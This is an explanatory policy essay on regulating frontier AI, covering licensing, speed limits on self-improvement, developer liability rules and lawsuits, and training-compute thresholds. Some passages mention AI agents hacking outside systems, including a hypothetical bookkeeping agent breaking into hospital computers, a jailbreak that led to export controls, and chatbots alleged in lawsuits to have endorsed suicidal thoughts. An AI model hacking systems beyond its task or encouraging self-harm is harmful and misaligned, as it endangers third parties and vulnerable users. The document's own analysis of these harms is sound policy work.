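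Under the first principle, companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. Under the second, the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Under the fifth, as Parekh (2026) describes it in *AI*, a qualified agency would block models that reached a capability threshold without safety and security to match. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies use for capability research, but came to prefer thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

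Parekh calls the combination close to a "license to train", because the agency could act without an imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would allow a suspension only if catastrophe were imminent. Parekh's description is fair for models above a threshold, if the developer has to prove that its safeguards are adequate. But a power to block is weaker than a licence if the agency has to act to stop the training. If an overworked agency never reached a decision, the training could go ahead, whereas under a licensing system the developer would still be waiting.

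The speed limit deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) says companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. People and older models could continue the work, so development would slow down without stopping. The wait would give evaluators time to study a model before it helped build its successor.

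Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving future models. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to better protect the weights and improve the models' alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even the minimum proposed legal wait is longer than six weeks, so a company that adopted it alone might lose most of its lead. This is a good reason to want a law, and it also explains why Anthropic has gone no further than 14 days by itself.

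Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This would put the burden of proof on companies, but Parekh points out that OpenAI named no government role or means of enforcement.

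Politicians had not acted by early December. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen reported that no new laws had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for a slowdown. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and are preparing legislation, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

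### Who can afford a licence?

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means that an industry has come to control its regulator, but VandeHei and Allen explain that Sacks uses it to mean rules that giants can afford and startups can't. Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he had made a broader accusation in September.

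The economic argument that requiring safety cases favors large companies is sound. If a safety case costs $10 million, a company that spends $1 billion on a model adds 1% to its costs. A startup with $20 million spends half its money before it has a product. Large companies also have the staff to advise an authority on what makes a good safety case, and they will tend to recommend the kind they already know how to write.

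Most of Sacks's small custom models would probably never need a licence, however. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research, and to concentrate on the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. Amodei's June plan also applies only above a threshold. A company that can pay for frontier training can usually pay for a safety case, but a new competitor would face that cost just as it was about to catch up with the leaders, when the added expense would most benefit those leaders.

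The exemption may also be hard to keep. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and customise. If officials shared this concern and lowered the threshold, they would reduce that danger but also make Sacks's criticism much more accurate. Anthropic may well gain from rules that burden its rivals, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the plan would also let an agency stop Anthropic's own training runs.

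### Open models

Publishing a model's weights lets universities study it, small firms adapt it, and countries without a frontier developer run advanced AI without depending on a foreign company. Strict licensing could end this for frontier models. The developer of an open model can't check users' identities, monitor what they do or shut the model down, so an authority that required these controls would have to refuse a licence. The most capable AI would then belong to a few companies that sell access to it, which is also dangerous.

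The London scientists considered delays especially important for open models, which nobody can recall after release, but did not call for a ban. Developers could also remove dangerous biological material from the training data, one of the few safeguards that might survive publication. The scientists admitted that this is not a lasting solution by itself.

A delay is a reasonable compromise if the danger is a list of software flaws that engineers can repair in two months. It is less useful if the danger is a recipe for a virus, because the world will still be vulnerable to viruses two months later. The authority then has to decide whether to refuse indefinitely. If another country's developers publish a similar model anyway, the refusal will have greatly hindered domestic researchers and protected nobody.

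### Judging a safety case

Safety cases only partly make up for officials' lack of expertise, because officials still have to notice what is missing from a long technical argument written by people who know the model far better. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning from aviation. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Regulators grounded the plane only after two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, had killed 346 people.

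Amodei suggests two remedies. The first is to have the testing done by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, since they are not bound by civil-service salaries. But these organisations might compete for business by being lenient, as auditors are tempted to do when clients can go elsewhere. The second is to place evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's. Parekh compares them to the examiners who work on site at large banks. The evaluators could learn how a company behaves between applications, when it is not preparing for an inspection.

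Speed is a related problem. Amodei notes that a new medicine typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval system. Several generations of AI models appear in that time, so a licensing authority would have to decide in weeks to be useful. It could do this only if reviewers had access to the model from early in its training.

A more basic objection is that no one knows how to give the kind of high-confidence, quantitative proof that the Venice scientists asked for, or the mathematical proofs that the Beijing scientists mentioned as one possibility. An authority that accepted weak safety cases would give the public false confidence, while one that insisted on strong cases would turn down every advanced model, which would amount to a moratorium that no legislature had voted for.

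Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that most models should pass for now because their abilities are limited, and that companies that need better methods to get a licence will have a reason to fund them. If the methods still don't arrive, they write, "extreme governance measures" would be needed to stop companies cutting corners. The disagreement is therefore over what should happen to a very powerful model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous. People who think such a model could kill millions will accept the moratorium, while those who think this unlikely will object that it would lose years of medical research and give an advantage to any country that doesn't wait.

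### Does any country require approval?

The United States came close to licensing AI models in June 2026, a few days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June Anthropic shut down access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the administration had placed them under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt, the administration acted because it had heard from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, about a jailbreak, which is a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

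The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5 (webindia123, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). A frontier model was therefore off the market for 18 days, until officials were satisfied. But they stepped in after the release, so the episode was closer to a suspension than to pre-release licensing.

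The American government has shown that it will stop a model without a licensing law when it is worried enough. Opponents overlook this when they compare licensing with a government that leaves companies alone, as they often do. Masnick observed that some investors who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models were now cheering as Trump did so. The episode also shows why the form of a licensing law matters. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that decisions are not arbitrary or secret.

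In March 2024 India's technology ministry told online platforms to get government approval before offering the public AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Its main concerns were unlawful content, bias and elections. It dropped the requirement two weeks later, after the industry protested.

China's filing rules come closest to prior approval in practice, but they deal largely with political and social content. In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission but can release a model without its consent. None of these governments appears to require a developer to prove, before release, that a frontier model won't contribute to a catastrophe. A smaller country might have such a rule, but without a frontier developer of its own it could do little more than keep foreign models out.

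## Making developers liable for foreseeable harms

In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues ask regulators to hold the developers and owners of frontier models accountable for harms that can be "reasonably foreseen and prevented", including those that foreseeably follow from releasing "powerful AI systems whose behavior they cannot predict". Unlike a licensing law, which lets an authority stop a dangerous release in advance, liability leaves the decision to the developer, who has to pay if the model then hurts someone.

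That last clause closes a large loophole. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that does bookkeeping, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers to find a missing invoice. The engineers can truthfully say that they never expected this. If a court asked only whether they could have foreseen that particular act, the company would probably escape liability, and developers would be safer in court the less they understood their own models. Under the clause, the court would ask whether the company could have foreseen that a powerful agent it didn't understand would eventually do serious damage. The law already holds people who keep tigers liable without requiring them to know which visitor the tiger will bite.

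The meaning of "prevented" is less clear. A developer can prevent any harm by not releasing the model, and a court that reasoned this way would hold developers liable for almost every harm. A more cautious court would ask which safeguards were available. Bengio and colleagues don't choose between these readings. They also ask regulators to clarify responsibilities under "existing liability frameworks", so they apparently thought the law already covered part of the problem. The paper has only a few sentences on liability, and the University of Oxford press release about the paper omits the demand.

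### What an injured person has to prove

The hospital's most obvious claim is for negligence. It must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, even though the hospital was never a customer, and that the developer breached that duty by doing less than a reasonably careful company would have done. It must also prove that the breach caused the break-in and that the hospital suffered a kind of damage the law recognises.

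Breach is likely to be the hardest of these to prove, because the hospital needs to know what the developer tested, what it found and what a better safeguard would have cost. Most of that evidence is on the developer's servers. Causation can also be hard to prove, especially if a customer switched off a safeguard or a criminal was directing the agent.

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove breach. Courts apply it to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain dangerous however careful people are. Product liability is a related set of rules for manufacturers and sellers. The claimant has to show that the product was defective, which can mean that its design was faulty or that it lacked a proper warning. In many American states, a claimant who challenges the design has to show that a safer one was feasible, so much of the argument is again about reasonable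 care.

| | Negligence | Strict liability | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer owed the claimant care | The activity is one that carries strict liability | The defendant made or sold the product |
| Breach | The developer was careless | Nothing to prove | The product was defective |
| Causation | The carelessness caused the harm | The activity caused the harm | The defect caused the harm |
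| Damage | A loss the law recognises | A loss the law recognises | Usually injury or damage to property |

American lawyers disagree about how well these rules fit AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the common law is flexible enough to deal with new technology, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he said criminal laws against hacking may fail because they require proof of intent, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston warned that current law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something criminal by human standards, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The gap is presumably widest when the developer took reasonable care and the agent hacked somebody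 anyway, because negligence law then gives the victim no compensation.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless for leaving a barge unattended in New York harbour. He reasoned that a careful person takes a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. When a precaution only makes an accident less likely, P is the reduction in probability. A filter that removes a 1% chance of a $500 million loss is therefore worth $5 million, and under this test a developer that omits it is negligent only if it costs less than that.

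A company that expects courts to apply this rule will buy the $2 million filter because paying for the accident would cost more. Under strict liability, it would buy the same filter but would also have to pay for accidents that no worthwhile precaution could prevent, which gives it a reason to release fewer risky models. The court also wouldn't have to calculate B and P for safety methods that perhaps only the developer understands.

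This reasoning assumes that the firm can pay. Suppose a precaution removes a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, which makes it worth $1 billion to society. A firm with $50 billion in assets can lose only $50 billion, so the precaution is worth only $50 million to it. In general, when a firm weighs P × L, it ignores any part of L that exceeds its total assets. If the precaution costs $200 million, the firm would be $150 million worse off for buying it, even though the benefit to society is five times the cost.

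Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can make it worse by paying out its cash to shareholders, who normally lose no more than their shares when the company fails, or by moving its riskiest work into a small subsidiary. Managers do have other reasons to prevent a catastrophe, since they and their families would have to live through it, and a developer worth a trillion dollars has far more to lose than one worth fifty billion. But liability still gives the weakest incentive to prevent the disasters that most worried Bengio and colleagues.

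### Insurance and punitive damages

One possible fix is to require developers to carry insurance. If the law required $200 billion of cover, the precaution in the example would save the insurer an expected $200 million, which it could pass on as a lower premium. That is four times the firm's incentive without insurance, but only a fifth of the precaution's value to society. The insurer would also have a reason to do some of a regulator's work by inspecting developers and refusing to cover reckless ones.

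Nuclear power shows how much such a scheme can cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy private insurance and promise to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, the two layers cover roughly $16 billion, or 1.6% of the loss in the example. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have less than $1 trillion in capital worldwide. Nobody therefore sells full cover for a trillion-dollar disaster, and a law requiring it would amount to a ban. Critics also doubt that insurers can price a kind of accident that has never happened. If insurers charge careful and careless developers the same premium, developers lose the incentive to be careful.

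Weil proposed a second fix in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, the court would award punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's actual loss. The company would then pay for the catastrophe it risked while it still has the money.

In the example, the firm ignores $950 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. Suppose the same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first, with $20 million in damage. To make up for the missing $950 million, a court would have to add $9.5 billion to the award for that accident. The firm can pay this, and its incentive to fix the flaw would then be about right.

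But $9.5 billion is 475 times the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. If it estimated 1% instead of 0.1%, the award would rise to $95 billion and bankrupt the company. Large awards would also tempt developers to hide small accidents, and some catastrophes may happen without a small accident first. Weil's proposal is clever and would probably improve incentives for some risks, but it requires more precise probability estimates than AI experts can provide.

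### Two European directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, before the *Science* paper appeared. Claimants would usually still have had to show fault, but courts could have given them much more help. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, judges could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the system caused the damage. These powers would have addressed the hospital's two difficulties.

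The proposal never had secure support. The Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, although Poland wanted to keep working on it while chairing the Council of member states in early 2025. On 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at the summit. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the proposal was already in difficulty. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) reports that the technology industry had also pushed for simpler rules.

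Some lawmakers and member states tried to save the AI liability proposal, according to *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025), but the EU's Official Journal published its formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025.

The Commission had proposed a revised Product Liability Directive at the same time, and the EU adopted it in October 2024, as Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* recounts. It keeps some of what the failed proposal offered. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants don't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order disclosure, and they can presume a defect or causation where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

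The new rules still leave important gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so the hospital would get nothing under them, although a patient hurt during the shutdown might. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes this defence. Developers of unpredictable models will want to use this defence. The last clause of the demand in *Science* would have encouraged courts to ask instead why a company released a powerful system that nobody understood.

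### What California removed from SB 1047

California nearly imposed a legal duty of care on frontier developers. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, with public support from Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed a safety plan, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

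The state's attorney general could have sued when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The civil penalty for a first violation would have been at most 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model that used $100 million of computing. That is much less than the damage from a $500 million disaster, so the duty itself probably mattered more than the penalty. A judge in an ordinary negligence case could have used the statute to help decide what a careful developer does.

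Opponents of SB 1047, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, said it would discourage innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the safety plan as a published framework, along with incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the required audits and the shutdown requirement. Large developers that break SB 53 face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't make them pay for the damage a catastrophe causes.

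SB 53 may still help claimants indirectly, because a company that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it gives them good evidence of carelessness. In 2025 California also passed AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove everything else, but the law removes the crudest version of the excuse that the *Science* clause was meant to defeat, and it applies to small models as well as frontier ones. A bill introduced in Rhode Island the same year would have gone further by imposing strict liability for some harms to people who weren't using the system.

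### Congress and the White House

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products. According to NBC News, the professionals would remain responsible for their own advice, and developers who acted recklessly would get no immunity.

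Three months later, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for a claim, and says that private parties and federal and state attorneys general could sue. The bill would also limit contracts that waive a developer's liability and require foreign providers to register an agent, according to the text on Congress.wiki. States could keep stronger protections that fit the bill's principles. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy, although the bill holds developers to the familiar standard of reasonable care.

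The debate became more urgent in 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. One case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that two House members responded with a bill requiring developers to be able to shut a model down immediately. If the bill became law, a developer without this ability would have great difficulty arguing in a negligence case that it had been careful.

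The table compares the federal proposals that deal most directly with who pays.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lummis bill, 2025 | Professionals, with developers partly shielded | Developers lose the shield if they are reckless or commit wilful misconduct |
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Developers and, in some cases, companies that deploy AI | Defective design, failure to warn and similar faults |
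| Senate draft, September 2026 | AI companies | Breach of a duty of care |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, 2026 | Developers | Failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills |
| CLAIM Act draft, October 2026 | Developers | Harm from their agents, even if they took reasonable care |

According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the Senate draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models, and it would override state AI laws. Hawley had first spoken of liability for "reckless" design, a harder standard to prove than the "reasonable limits" in the bill he and Senator Chris Murphy proposed.

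Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the CLAIM Act, drafted by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue. Under the draft, the hospital in the bookkeeping example could win without proving carelessness. The draft is stricter than the demand in *Science*, at least for agents, because Bengio and colleagues limited liability to harms that a developer could have foreseen and prevented.

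Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The White House says it favours liability but sees no need for new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that creators "are liable for what they build and generate", and he and David Sacks both argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. At about the same time, AI executives signed a commitment at the White House accepting responsibility for developing their technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding", which does not make it enforceable in court.

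### The cases against OpenAI

Courts have started to decide how existing law applies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed the chatbot company Character.AI for her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead in May 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that these claims could proceed because they concerned how the chatbot worked, including its default settings and missing safeguards, rather than the ideas in its messages. American law strongly protects speech, so a company would rather defend what its chatbot said than how it was designed.

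The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated their case with about a dozen others so that the parties could share evidence and settle common legal questions. The suits all allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

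Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and their deaths led to claims in two courts. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's killing, while a federal case brought for Soelberg's estate concerns his suicide. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case until the state case was over, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. This ruling and the coordination order are procedural, and neither decides whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

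Foreseeability is already in dispute in court. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The *Science* clause would help her less than it first seems to, because it deals with unpredictable models, and OpenAI's defence is that it could not have predicted what a user would do.

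State governments have used a different legal theory. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were not. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that the complaints allege that the company's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research helped create a false appearance of safety. OpenAI may therefore face legal consequences for a voluntary promise that no regulator could enforce.

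These suits resemble another part of the *Science* proposal, which would make developers liable if their safety claims later proved false. Bengio and colleagues meant technical claims made to a regulator, whereas the states rely largely on what OpenAI told parents and the public. The states also raise concerns about rogue agents, and Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of them. But most of the alleged harms are to individual users, and courts could rule on all of them without deciding who is liable when a model shuts down a power grid.

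### Can liability prevent a catastrophe?

The first argument for liability is that a developer understands its own model better than any official does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge without waiting for a detailed rule. Liability also costs the government little, because injured people and their lawyers enforce it. It can cover harm from a model that only the company's own staff use, which a rule about releases would miss. Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose internal documents. In one California case, a judge gave OpenAI about a week to hand over a man's chat logs to the woman who said he was threatening her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

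These advantages apply to harms that a company can afford. A developer with $50 billion in assets has a strong reason to prevent a $500 million cyberattack if it expects to pay for one. Even then, courts are slow compared with AI development. Fourteen months after the Raines sued, lawyers were still filing new cases that they expected to join the same proceeding, and OpenAI had released several generations of models in the meantime.

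The objection is much stronger for a catastrophe. A court cannot compensate the dead, or obtain compensation for the survivors from a bankrupt company. The threat of a lawsuit can still influence decisions beforehand, but the judgment-proof problem weakens that threat as the possible loss grows. A developer that sincerely believes its model is safe won't respond much to the threat either, and Bengio and colleagues worried about overconfidence as well as greed.

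In principle, people can sue before a disaster happens. In the Californian case, the judge ordered that the man's ChatGPT account stay blocked, which the plaintiff's lawyer said took less than one business day. But she was an identifiable person facing a specific danger. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that anyone could sue to prevent an existential threat. American federal courts generally require claimants to show a concrete and imminent injury of their own, but the risk of an engineered pandemic falls on everybody.

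Bengio and colleagues proposed liability alongside supervision. They wrote that it could prevent harm "together with consequential evaluations and safety cases", and they wanted licensing in reserve for the most capable systems. Under that arrangement, a regulator deals with losses too large for any company to pay and the courts deal with the rest, whereas Bessent and Sacks would rely only on the courts.

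## Using training compute as the trigger for rules

Registration, licensing and special liability rules for frontier models all depend on deciding which models are frontier models. A rule that covered every AI model would burden thousands of students and small firms, while a rule for "dangerous" models would leave developers unsure whether it applied to them. Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Engineers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP, and write the totals as powers of ten, so 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros and 10²⁶ is ten times as many.

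Legislators are interested in training compute, which is harmless in itself, because it gives them a rough idea of how capable a model will be before there is a finished model to test.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

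Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, it takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is close to the second case, with 405 billion parameters trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that model, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵.

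The table compares the two imaginary models with the main legal thresholds.

| Threshold | Where it applies | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU: general-purpose model | Above (63 times the threshold) | Above (360 times) |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumed systemic risk | Below (63% of the threshold) | Above (3.6 times) |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York and the revoked US order | Below (6.3%) | Below (36%) |

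The smaller model would cross the 10²⁵ threshold at its current size if the company trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

Estimating training compute takes more care for some models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The formula should use the smaller number. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, the result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold for systemic risk. Using the larger number would give about 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

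A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100s, which were common AI chips in 2024, working for 100 days. This assumes the run achieves 40% of each chip's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take a tenth as many chips and cost about $14 million. Newer chips make both runs cheaper.

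### The thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order also covered computing clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations a second and had very fast internal networking. A cluster running at 40% of that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

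These thresholds lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind those controls. No federal rule has used a compute threshold for models since.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, although the developer can argue otherwise when it notifies the European Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, according to its July 2025 guidelines as reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The guidelines add a much lower figure, 10²³, which the Commission uses together with what a model can generate to decide whether the model counts as general-purpose.

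A mistake about the threshold can now be expensive, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Both laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ puts the model above the threshold.

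### Pressure to change the numbers

The European threshold has been disputed since before it was enforceable. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bengio and other experts supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. Since the Act already lets developers present arguments, these experts presumably wanted a fuller procedure.

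The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, which doesn't require Parliament to pass a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing it, although "tens of models" were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September.

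California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department can't change the definition itself. Starting in 2028, New York's new AI office will send the state legislature annual reports that recommend changes.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in June, a tenth of California's. David Sacks's complaint about the cost to small firms was partly about this figure. The leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

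This would be a strong objection to a law based on compute alone. But Anthropic's June proposal would cover a developer only if it also had annual AI revenue of more than $500 million or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An independent developer who spent $14 million on a training run would be exempt. Sacks's criticism applies better to the EU's presumption, which has no revenue test.

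### What the scientists asked for

None of these numbers comes from the scientists' dialogues. IDAIS participants in Beijing proposed "compute or capability thresholds" for registration, but they didn't say how much compute they had in mind, which kind of threshold they preferred, or whether a model had to cross both. The "or" most naturally means that crossing either would be enough.

In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues chose capability milestones as the trigger. They used computing power only to identify the systems that most urgently needed scrutiny, the few trained on "billion-dollar supercomputers". At roughly $35,000 per chip, including networking and housing, $1 billion would have bought about 29,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The phrase therefore fits the American threshold better than the European one, but it was a description of the industry in 2024, not a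 proposed legal test.

IDAIS participants based both their early-warning thresholds in Venice and the cyber thresholds in the London text published by Tsinghua AIR on capability alone. The dialogues therefore never settled on a compute trigger, and governments that left it out of the summit texts omitted only half of one phrase. Legislators who wrote compute into law relied on it more than the scientists had asked.

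### Why legislators chose compute anyway

A developer has to choose its model's size and the amount of data before reserving chips, so it knows roughly how much compute a run will take before the run starts. An authority can therefore use a compute threshold to ask for a risk assessment, or for better protection of the weights, before training begins, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes. A key advantage, according to the paper, is that runs below the threshold would avoid the burden placed on those above it. The paper also predicts that the burden on the industry as a whole would be small, since only a few companies can train frontier models, and they do so only once or twice a year.

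Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the fullest case for compute triggers in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is easy to measure, roughly tracks both capability and cost, and is hard to reduce without making the model worse. But they would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which precautions a developer must take.

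A compute threshold is most useful for identifying who is exempt. A university group that trains a model for $100,000 can be sure, without hiring a lawyer, that it is far below 10²⁵ FLOP. A test based on capability might require that group to run expensive biological and cyber evaluations just to prove that the law doesn't apply.

California's criteria for revising its definition fit this reasoning. The state tells its Department of Technology to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but has a mixed record on the third.

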